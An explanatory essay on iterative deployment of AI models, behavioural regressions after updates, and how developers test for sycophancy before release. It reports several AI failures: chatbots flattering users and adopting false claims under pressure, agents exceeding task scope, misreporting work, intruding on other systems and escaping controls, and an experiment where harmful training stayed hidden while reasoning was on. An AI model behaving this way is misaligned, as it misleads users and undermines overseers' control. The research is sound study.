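# Iterative deployment as a safety practice: releasing AI models in stages, fixing them in public, and catching changes in behaviour in time

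## What iterative deployment is and what counts as a behavioural regression

Iterative deployment means releasing AI models early and in frequent steps, watching how they behave in use, and using what is learned to correct them and prepare the next release. OpenAI uses the term for its own approach, which it described in a submission to a US government agency as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" while helping society adjust (OpenAI, 2024). As a safety practice, it depends on ordinary use revealing faults that tests before release miss, and on the developer fixing them before they do much damage.

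Some of those faults are in behaviour. An update can make a chatbot more likely to flatter users even if it knows as much as before, or more. How such a change happens depends on how developers build and update the product, which is more complicated than the phrase "a new model" suggests.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built in layers, and its developer can change most of them separately. The bottom layer is the base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A base model makes a poor assistant on its own because it simply continues the text it is given.

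Post-training turns the base model into a usable one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses that people or existing models have written. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave.

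The relative weight of these signals matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total score is a weighted sum of accuracy and user approval. A blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.74. If accuracy counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70, and training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has added flattering text to the training data. OpenAI also tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. The combination can behave differently from its parts, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

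Unlike the changes described so far, editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, leaves the weights unchanged and takes only minutes. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. The company later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after adding it.

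The same post describes two other changes from that spring. One lowered the default reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. Users complained that the product had become less intelligent. The other was a bug that kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had sat idle for an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic found that its API, through which outside programmers call the models directly, was unaffected, so the product had got worse although the underlying models had not.

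Reasoning effort can also hide a change in the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan induced the change on purpose and saw this in a single small reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products. Still, a developer who turns reasoning down to save money may expose behaviour that earlier tests missed.

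Memory is another such setting. Many chatbots keep a profile of the user and add it to the start of each new conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, distilled them into memory profiles, and asked several models for personal advice with and without the profiles. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave overly agreeable advice 45% more often and Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 33% more often, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that placing a single paragraph about the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss these effects.

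Faults in the systems that run a model can also cause behavioural regressions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced weeks of poor answers to three faults in its servers. One of them sent requests to wrongly configured machines, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Those faults mostly lowered the quality of answers, but a fault in surrounding code can do more harm. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the Grok team at Elon Musk's company xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path" for the chatbot's replies with Nazi references in July 2025.

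A model's name is therefore a weak guide to what a user will get. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with GPT-4o through the API, which OpenAI's documentation presented as the same model. They held the same kinds of 20-turn conversation with each, using a second model to play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, and the website version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often.

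### Three practices that people confuse

Developers release things gradually in at least three ways, and each can reveal something different.

In a staged release, a developer gives one model to successively larger or less trusted groups, and decides before each step whether to go on. Since the model stays fixed, anything new that appears at a later stage comes from the new people and what they do with it. Staged release is useful for studying misuse, and it limits how many people a fault can reach while the developer is still looking for problems. It takes time, and the developer has to keep control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, and gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its makers opened a hosted version.

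The core of iterative deployment is releasing successive models frequently. Developers can learn from use what the last version got wrong in time to fix it in the next, and then see whether the fix worked. The weakness is that each lesson concerns a model that is about to be replaced, and the update that fixes one fault may introduce another. Iterative deployment also does not require starting with small groups, so unless the developer combines it with staged release, every user gets the new version at about the same time.

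*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change to a system already in use that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The change may be to the weights, the system prompt or the rules that route requests. The developer can still learn a good deal from a silent update, since users who have heard no announcement react without expectations. But outsiders learn almost nothing, because they cannot connect an odd answer to a change they do not know about.

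Outsiders have still detected the effects. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models and found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 had improved at the same task. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API name for ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed. Outsiders usually cannot determine the cause of such a reversal. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where a different model takes over the name, but the two can look identical from outside.

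Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight publish release notes, but only two use them to flag changes relevant to safety. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name *deepseek-chat* for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

### From GPT-2 to "a limit to what we can learn in a lab"

The best-known staged release came before chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It added that holding the model back would limit who could reproduce the work at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. MIT Technology Review reported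 that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months.

| Date (2019) | Size released, in parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI began to call this a staged release in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the episode, explains that the intervals between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The later steps were at least formally conditional. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change the plan.

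By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused, though partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text only slightly higher than that of the next size down, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. These findings concern what people might do with the model. The staged release was not meant to catch changes in the model's own behaviour, and it left little room for repair because OpenAI could not take back weights that others had downloaded.

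That changed in June 2020, when OpenAI offered its next models, the GPT-3 family, only through an API and only to approved customers in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, smaller firms could not run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which an open release rules out. Because the models ran on its own machines, OpenAI could also alter them while people were using them, and in the same announcement it wrote of "constantly upgrading" the technology. The company could now correct a model in public or change it without telling anyone.

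OpenAI made the general case for iterative deployment in April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT appeared. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) stated that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that the company released new systems to a steadily broadening group of people, improving them as it learned. The same post mentions more than six months of safety work on GPT-4 before release, so OpenAI was not proposing public use as a replacement for testing. By 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* was arguing that deployment aids safety. The 2023 argument, however, rests only on the unpredictability of people, who will find uses and abuses that no laboratory foresees. Whether release is also a good way to find faults introduced by the developer's own updates needs separate evidence.

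### Worse than what?

A behavioural regression is an unintended change for the worse in how a model acts or speaks after an update, even if its abilities have improved. Judging whether a change is for the worse requires a baseline, and there are two candidates.

One is the previous version. It has the advantage that a developer can compute the difference. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, offers a simple statistic:

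$$D = \frac{\text{requests that the old and new versions handle differently}}{\text{all requests in the test set}}$$

The test set stays the same from one update to the next. Two versions handle a request differently if they produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. The paper points out that a measured difference is not necessarily a failure, because the new outcome may be better. The difference may also be noise. Kaplan cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for inconsistent results from a single version of an OpenAI model when researchers repeated a request, and recommends first comparing a model with itself to see how much apparent change is due to chance.

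The previous version is also a baseline that changes with each update. If each of ten updates makes a model slightly more agreeable, every one may pass a comparison with its predecessor even though the tenth is much more agreeable than the first.

The other baseline is the developer's written intention for how the model should behave, set out in a document like the Model Spec. It stays the same between revisions of the document, and developers can use it to identify faults that both versions of a model share. In conversations that Kirgis and colleagues held on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 was a clear improvement on its predecessor, but it was still sycophantic, which the Model Spec discourages. Applying a written intention requires judgement, because someone has to decide where tact becomes flattery. A developer therefore needs to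 compare a new model with the old version to detect a change, and with the document to judge whether the change is for the worse.

The word "unintended" excludes some changes that users would call regressions. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, it knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed. The decision was deliberate, though the company later agreed it was a bad one. The 100-word limit was a regression in the strict sense, because nobody meant it to hurt code quality.

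An invented example shows why a test of ability can miss such a change. A woman writes that she has 21,000 dollars saved, spends 3,000 a month, and wants to quit her job tomorrow to open a candle shop, which she expects to earn nothing until its tenth month. She asks how long her savings will last. Before the update, the chatbot answers that they will last seven months, points out that this leaves her about three months short, and suggests keeping the job for a while. After the update, it answers that they will last seven months, that she has obviously thought this through, and that it takes real courage to back yourself. A test that checks only the number gives both answers full marks, because the arithmetic is right both times. The statistic in *RADE* doesn't change either, because both versions answered the question. *RADE* warns of this gap and asks for content to be scored separately.

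Something close to this has happened in a controlled experiment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models on friendlier versions of ordinary chatbot answers. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the models refused harmful requests at similar rates. But their error rate on medical and factual questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and it was also larger when the user mentioned feeling sad. Some tests of ability would have caught part of this, but a developer who looked only at the usual scores for knowledge, mathematics and refusals would have seen nothing wrong with most of these models.

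## Deciding whether to learn from public release

If ordinary tests can miss changes like these, a developer has to choose between testing for longer and releasing the model to see what happens. OpenAI has argued for release in several posts over the years. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Testers cannot foresee everything that people will do with a model.
2. Real use reveals failures that testing missed.
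3. Today's failures resemble tomorrow's, so what developers learn from one model helps with the next.
4. Developers can fix a failure before it does much damage.
5. Society adapts better to many small steps than to a single large one.

So releasing models early and often is safer than holding them back until they seem ready.

The claim about society could be true even if developers learned nothing from use. The other four claims depend on each other, because finding a failure in public helps little if the fix comes too late or the next model fails in an unrelated way.

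### What GPT-3's users revealed

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) offers the best evidence that use reveals what testers miss. It looks back on about two years of selling access to GPT-3 and related models. The company had prepared mainly for people using the models to spread political disinformation or write malware. It stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied than it had expected, and included producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

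OpenAI had limited how much text the model could produce at once, because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer outputs, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger danger. Published benchmarks were not much help in assessing these risks. Some used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those real users write, and some ignored kinds of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse.

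OpenAI's expectations were wrong, and it corrected them by seeing how people used its models. But GPT-3 began as a private beta, and the finding about long outputs came from a pilot, so the company learned much of this from customers it had approved and could still watch fairly closely. This evidence supports letting some people use a model much more strongly than it supports releasing it to everyone at once.

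The lessons also concern misuse. A developer can build a system to look for users who break rules, such as spammers, but that system would miss a behavioural regression such as a chatbot starting to flatter its users, who have broken no rule and may like the flattery.

Tests before release can also catch faults in behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within the scope of its task and in how it reported its work to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that the year's incidents of AI agents intruding on other organisations' systems came largely from internal evaluations, not from customers. Those incidents were not harmless, but they show that a developer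 can encounter unexpected behaviour without releasing a model to the public. Testers cannot foresee every use, but the uses they miss don't necessarily have to come from the general public.

### Whether today's failures resemble tomorrow's

In March 2025 OpenAI tied its argument to a change in how it expects AI to develop. It said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, earlier systems are mainly useful for practice, and it makes sense to treat them more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. It now expects AGI to be one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is much like the one before, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

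The post gave GPT-2 as an example of the older, overcautious thinking. Miles Brundage, who had headed policy research at OpenAI and was first author of its 2022 report on misuse, publicly objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of that depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

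The record mostly supports Brundage, because the reasons OpenAI gave in 2019 all concerned misuse and it did release GPT-2 in stages. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since moved partway towards this reading. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but led the company to discover iterative deployment.

Whether the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced depends on what OpenAI could have known at the time. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody had released anything like it before. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, makes this point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thinks the purpose of iterative deployment is to find out whether a fear is justified while the developer can still switch the model off. The GPT-2 release only partly met that condition, because OpenAI could hold back the next larger version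 but could not recall the ones it had already released.

Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI might draw from this history. Nolan quotes him as saying that the post seemed to set up a burden of proof under which people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to stop a release. This matters for behavioural regressions because the evidence before launch is usually weak. A few testers may feel that something is off, or a noisy score may get slightly worse. Such evidence will almost never stop an update if the default is to release, but it might be enough to delay one if the developer first has to show that the update behaves well.

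OpenAI has since moved towards asking for more proof, at least in writing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepts the logic of iterative deployment. But he told Nolan that it works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems always differ so little. If a new model differs from the old one in twenty ways and users start to behave oddly, any of the twenty changes could be the cause.

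Trager's condition is sensible, but it is harder to meet than it sounds. The change in how the model acts has to be small, and the developer may not know whether it is until people use the model. Even a small edit can change behaviour a lot, as Anthropic found when one line about the length of answers made its programming assistant worse. Frequent releases also leave less time to watch each version. If a developer ships an update every two weeks and a harm takes a month to show, the developer will have shipped two more updates before anyone sees it, and it will be hard to tell which update caused it.

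Mowshowitz doubts the continuity and expects what he calls phase changes, points at which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks several OpenAI releases already felt like jumps, including GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. He points out that when capabilities grow exponentially, a developer who waits to see harm before responding will respond too late. Even so, he supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop." A company that uses each release only to learn how to make the next one does not meet that condition.

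OpenAI says in its post that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and that it may limit riskier systems to trusted users or constrained settings. Critics sometimes make the post sound less hedged than it is.

The assumption of continuity holds up fairly well for chatbot behaviour. Sycophancy has appeared in one model after another, so a test that a developer builds after one bad update is likely to be useful for the next. It is much less clear whether lessons from a chatbot that flatters people will apply to an agent that can run commands on thousands of computers. Most of the disagreement between OpenAI and Mowshowitz is about such agents.

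### Whether the fix comes soon enough, and for whom

Even when the lessons carry over, some people experience the failure first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before developers have fully mitigated them. This is true almost by definition, since a developer who had already fixed everything would have nothing to learn from release. The decision therefore depends on how bad the failures are and how long they last.

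David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026, thinks that the failures have become too bad. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that "the time for trial and error is over," as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his argument that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where layers of safeguards keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down.

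The objection is strong for failures that nobody can undo, because a method that works by making mistakes is acceptable only if people can survive them. But the incidents that Robinson cites, such as a swarm of agents escaping their controls, happened largely during internal work. They count against a culture of fixing things afterwards, but are less relevant to whether OpenAI should release an ordinary chatbot update. If an update makes a chatbot too agreeable, developers can usually restore the old version, and the harm depends a good deal on how quickly they do it.

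OpenAI's remaining argument is that society needs time to get used to AI. Altman writes that society has to contend with each new level of capability and that this cannot happen in a vacuum. OpenAI's *Ten years*, a retrospective on the company, calls iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and says it lets people form intuitions about the technology. This is plausible, since teachers who saw a mediocre essay-writing chatbot in 2022 had some warning before much better ones arrived. But neither post offers evidence on how well people have adapted, and such evidence would be hard to collect.

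Releases can also reduce the time to adapt that they are meant to provide. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and that it helped turn OpenAI into a product company. If each release speeds up the next, society has smaller changes to adapt to but less time for each.

Adapting to a new ability is easier than adapting to a behavioural regression, because people are more likely to notice the new ability. They can see that a chatbot has learned to write code, and change how they work. They are unlikely to notice that it has become a little more flattering since last week, especially if the developer has not announced an update. The argument that society needs time to adapt is therefore a reason to release new capabilities in steps, but almost no reason to accept faults in behaviour.

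### People who never agreed to be test subjects

Nolan also quotes Chaudhry as calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public," which he says no other industry could get away with. That is a slight exaggeration, since drug companies also test their products on people before they know all the effects. But volunteers in a drug trial know they are in one, have been told the main risks, and can leave, whereas chatbot users may not know that the model has changed or that its developer is waiting to see how they react.

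It is a weak defence for a developer to say that users chose the product and accepted its terms. Users cannot learn about a particular change from terms that allow any change, and they cannot weigh a risk they have not heard of.

A better reply is that waiting also harms people. If an update gives better medical answers, people who get the old ones for another three months are worse off, and they didn't agree to that either. Every option affects some people who haven't agreed to it. This is a fair argument against holding back every update until it is perfect, but it doesn't help much in choosing between releasing to everyone and starting with a small group, because a short trial delays the benefits by days or weeks.

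Developers could also give users a choice by recruiting volunteers for early versions, announcing each update, and letting people stay on the old version for a while. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and their conversations may be very different from those of someone who is lonely or ill. People who know they are testing a model may also react to it differently. Developers who rely only on volunteers therefore miss some of what they could learn from a public release, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a change that might affect people's health or relationships.

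Even if users consent to the risks of a release, other people affected by it may not have. If a chatbot encourages a man to cut off his family, for example, his family never agreed to that risk. Individual consent cannot settle whether to take such risks, and some critics think companies shouldn't decide either. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

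### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have a standard reason to share that worry: a firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. Two recent papers model how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Both are about AI spreading through a whole economy, a much bigger change than a chatbot update, and they reach different conclusions about speed. They differ mostly because of one assumption, which also matters for updates.

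Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability, $\mu$, that the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to how advanced the technology has become, and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more optimistic:

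$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one. In the paper's example, $\mu$ starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 0.05 a year, which means an average wait of 20 years. Solving the equation gives a probability of about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

The equation doesn't include how many sectors use the technology, so society learns as much by waiting as by adopting it everywhere. Early adoption therefore adds a risk of getting stuck with the technology and provides no extra information, so the best path is slow. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, because the possible damage then also grows faster. Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they ignore the damage that falls on others. One remedy in the paper is a regulatory sandbox,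 which lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely and makes the others wait.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that learning depends on use. In the first of the model's two periods, society chooses a level of use, $x$, between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is also $x$, so society learns nothing if it doesn't use the technology.

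Suppose that full use brings a benefit $b$ in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. Suppose also that society can stop using the technology whenever it likes. The expected value of full use in the first period is then

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

where $\delta$ is the weight that society puts on the second period. The first two terms are the gamble of using the technology now. The last is the benefit of continuing later, which society does only if no harm has appeared.

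With the invented values $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$, a society that could not learn would adopt the technology only if the probability of harm were below 25%. One that learns through use should adopt it at any probability up to about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, it accepts an expected loss now to find out whether the technology is safe. (The 39% is calculated from the payoff, because the January 2024 draft prints the general threshold with a minus sign where this payoff implies a plus.)

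Gans then compares how learning through use and learning in a laboratory each change the level of use in the first period, relative to a society that cannot learn. "Optimistic" here means expecting, before learning anything, that the benefits will outweigh the harm.

| How society learns about harm | If it can stop using the technology | If it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; may adopt faster if pessimistic |
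| By waiting or in a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

So the two papers differ in their factual assumptions rather than in their views of what is valuable. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say that early use might help people learn and might justify experiments in a few sectors.

Two things weaken the table's case for releasing a chatbot update quickly, even though the developer can reverse the update and some of its faults appear only in use. First, putting the old model back does not undo harm the update has already done to people. Second, a developer can get most of the information from a small part of the exposure, as long as someone looks at the conversations. In Gans's model, 1% of full use gives only a 1% chance of discovering the harm. But for a chatbot with a billion exchanges a day, 1% is still ten million exchanges, which is enough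 to reveal any fault that isn't very rare.

### How much harm comes before a fix

A rough calculation shows how much a small first stage can save. Suppose that an update has a harmful fault, and that:

- $N$ is the number of exchanges that people have with the chatbot each day
- $p$ is the share of exchanges that use the new version
- $r$ is the share of those that are harmful
- $s$ is the share of exchanges that the developer inspects
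- $k$ is the number of harmful cases that reviewers must see before they recognise a problem
- $F$ is the number of days that the fix takes

The new version produces $Npr$ harmful exchanges a day, and reviewers see $Nprs$ of them. On average they need $k/(Nprs)$ days to see $k$ cases. The number of harmful exchanges during that time is

$$Npr \times \frac{k}{Nprs} = \frac{k}{s}$$

The fix then takes another $F$ days, during which people have $NprF$ more harmful exchanges. The total is about

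$$H \approx \frac{k}{s} + NprF$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1 billion exchanges a day, 20 in every 100,000 are harmful, the developer inspects 0.1% of all exchanges, reviewers need to see 10 cases, and the fix takes 4 days.

| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges per day | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Time until reviewers see 10 cases | 1.2 hours | 5 days |
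| Harmful exchanges before detection | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful exchanges during the repair | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 810,000 | 18,000 |

The small stage prevents about 98% of the harm, all of it during the repair and none during detection. If reviewers see one exchange in a thousand, about ten thousand harmful exchanges will have happened by the time they have seen ten. Having fewer users makes this take longer but doesn't change the number.

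There is therefore little to gain from making the first stage very small. Going from 1% of exchanges to 0.1% would prevent another 7,200 harmful exchanges, but detection would take 50 days. Keeping the stage at 1% and inspecting ten times as many exchanges would prevent 9,000 and cut detection to half a day. The trial also has to be large and long enough to turn up the ten cases that reviewers need. A two-day trial at 1% would turn up only about four, so the developer would miss the fault and release the model to everyone.

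The formula assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful exchange when they see one. This is doubtful for flattery, because a single warm reply usually looks fine. If reviewers recognise only one case in ten, 100,000 harmful exchanges will happen before detection, and the total for the small stage rises from 18,000 to 108,000. In that case, giving reviewers a better description of what to look for would prevent more harm than making the trial smaller.

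It also assumes that harm is visible immediately. Some harm builds up slowly, as when a person comes to rely on a chatbot that always agrees with them. If the signs take $L$ days to appear, harmful exchanges continue for those days as well, adding $NprL$ to the total. A two-week delay adds 2.8 million harmful exchanges under full release and 28,000 at 1%. Slow harm therefore makes a small first stage more valuable, but only if the stage lasts longer than the delay.

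The count also gives every harmful exchange the same weight. Excessive praise for a bad poem counts as much as encouragement to stop taking medication, although a later fix can't help someone who has already stopped. The count doesn't show who gets hurt either. The 18,000 exchanges might be one bad answer each for 18,000 people, or a hundred each for 180 people who were already in trouble. A first stage also puts all the early risk on the people the developer chooses for it, which is a good reason to ask their permission first.

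## Testing behaviour before anyone outside uses the model

Even a small first stage exposes people to the new version, so it makes sense for the developer to run its own tests first, because faults found there harm no users. These tests can start from the developer's written standard for the model.

### From a written standard to a test

OpenAI's Model Spec has a few hard rules that users cannot override, mostly against serious harm, and a larger set of defaults, such as being truthful and avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document usually describes the behaviour the company is aiming for up to three months ahead. A current model can therefore fall short of the spec without having got worse. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. Anyone may use its text for any purpose, including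 building tests.

The Model Spec, as The Decoder quotes it, says models should act like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". To turn this line into a test, a developer needs a situation in which the two kinds of model would answer differently. Suppose a man pastes in a letter applying for work as a hospital porter. The letter is friendly, but it never names the job or mentions his experience. He writes that he is proud of it and will send it tonight, and asks what the chatbot thinks. The developer then writes a rubric, a short note on what the grader should look for. An answer might pass if it points out both gaps, however kindly, and fail if it only praises the letter or polishes the wording.

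Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests whether its models follow all the parts of the Model Spec that concern text. The test set has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, each with its own rubric. To check the rubrics, they wrote good and bad answers, had people label them, and looked for cases where the rubric led to a different verdict from the human label. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

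The overall score is not much use for catching a regression. Each clause has fewer than three conversations on average, so a model that began to fail every conversation about one clause would lose only about half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and recommend comparing models section by section. A developer needs a dedicated test to detect a moderate rise in sycophancy.

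### Measuring sycophancy

The easiest kind of sycophancy to measure is giving up a right answer because the user objects. Researchers ask a question with a known answer, disagree with the model's correct reply, and count how often it switches. *SycEval*, a benchmark that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes, also counts switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Both counts matter because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first, but would also keep its wrong answers when users correctly objected.

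According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model that cannot finish its reasoning tends to change its answers in either direction, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When it has room to reason, the corrections outweigh the new mistakes. Testers who cut replies short to save money can therefore mistake a change in reasoning for a change in character.

The wording of the objection matters too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not varying their scripted objections. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the script across about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models. In one part, a user responded to the model's judgement of a small moral dilemma, and the model then judged it again. They also ran each conversation without the user's response, to subtract the changes in judgement that would have happened anyway.

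When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without giving an opinion, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, so GPT-5 mini looks more sycophantic under the first wording and Claude Haiku 4.5 under the second. The effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's own answers varied. A developer who tests with only one wording, and mostly on questions the model answers consistently, could miss a large change in behaviour.

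*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user keeps arguing. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of something false, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and wrote a new one-sentence argument after each reply. The test used 100 questions with a false premise and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype was true. The table shows how often four commercial models "collapsed", meaning they stated the false claim as their own general view.

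| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false premises include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model got wrong from the start. In most of the other cases, the model gave in to the arguments. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, that reasoning still contained the right answer in at least half of the collapses. They also found that a fixed script of four objections made DeepSeek V4 Pro collapse on 20% of the false premises, compared with 50% for the improvised arguments over the same number of turns.

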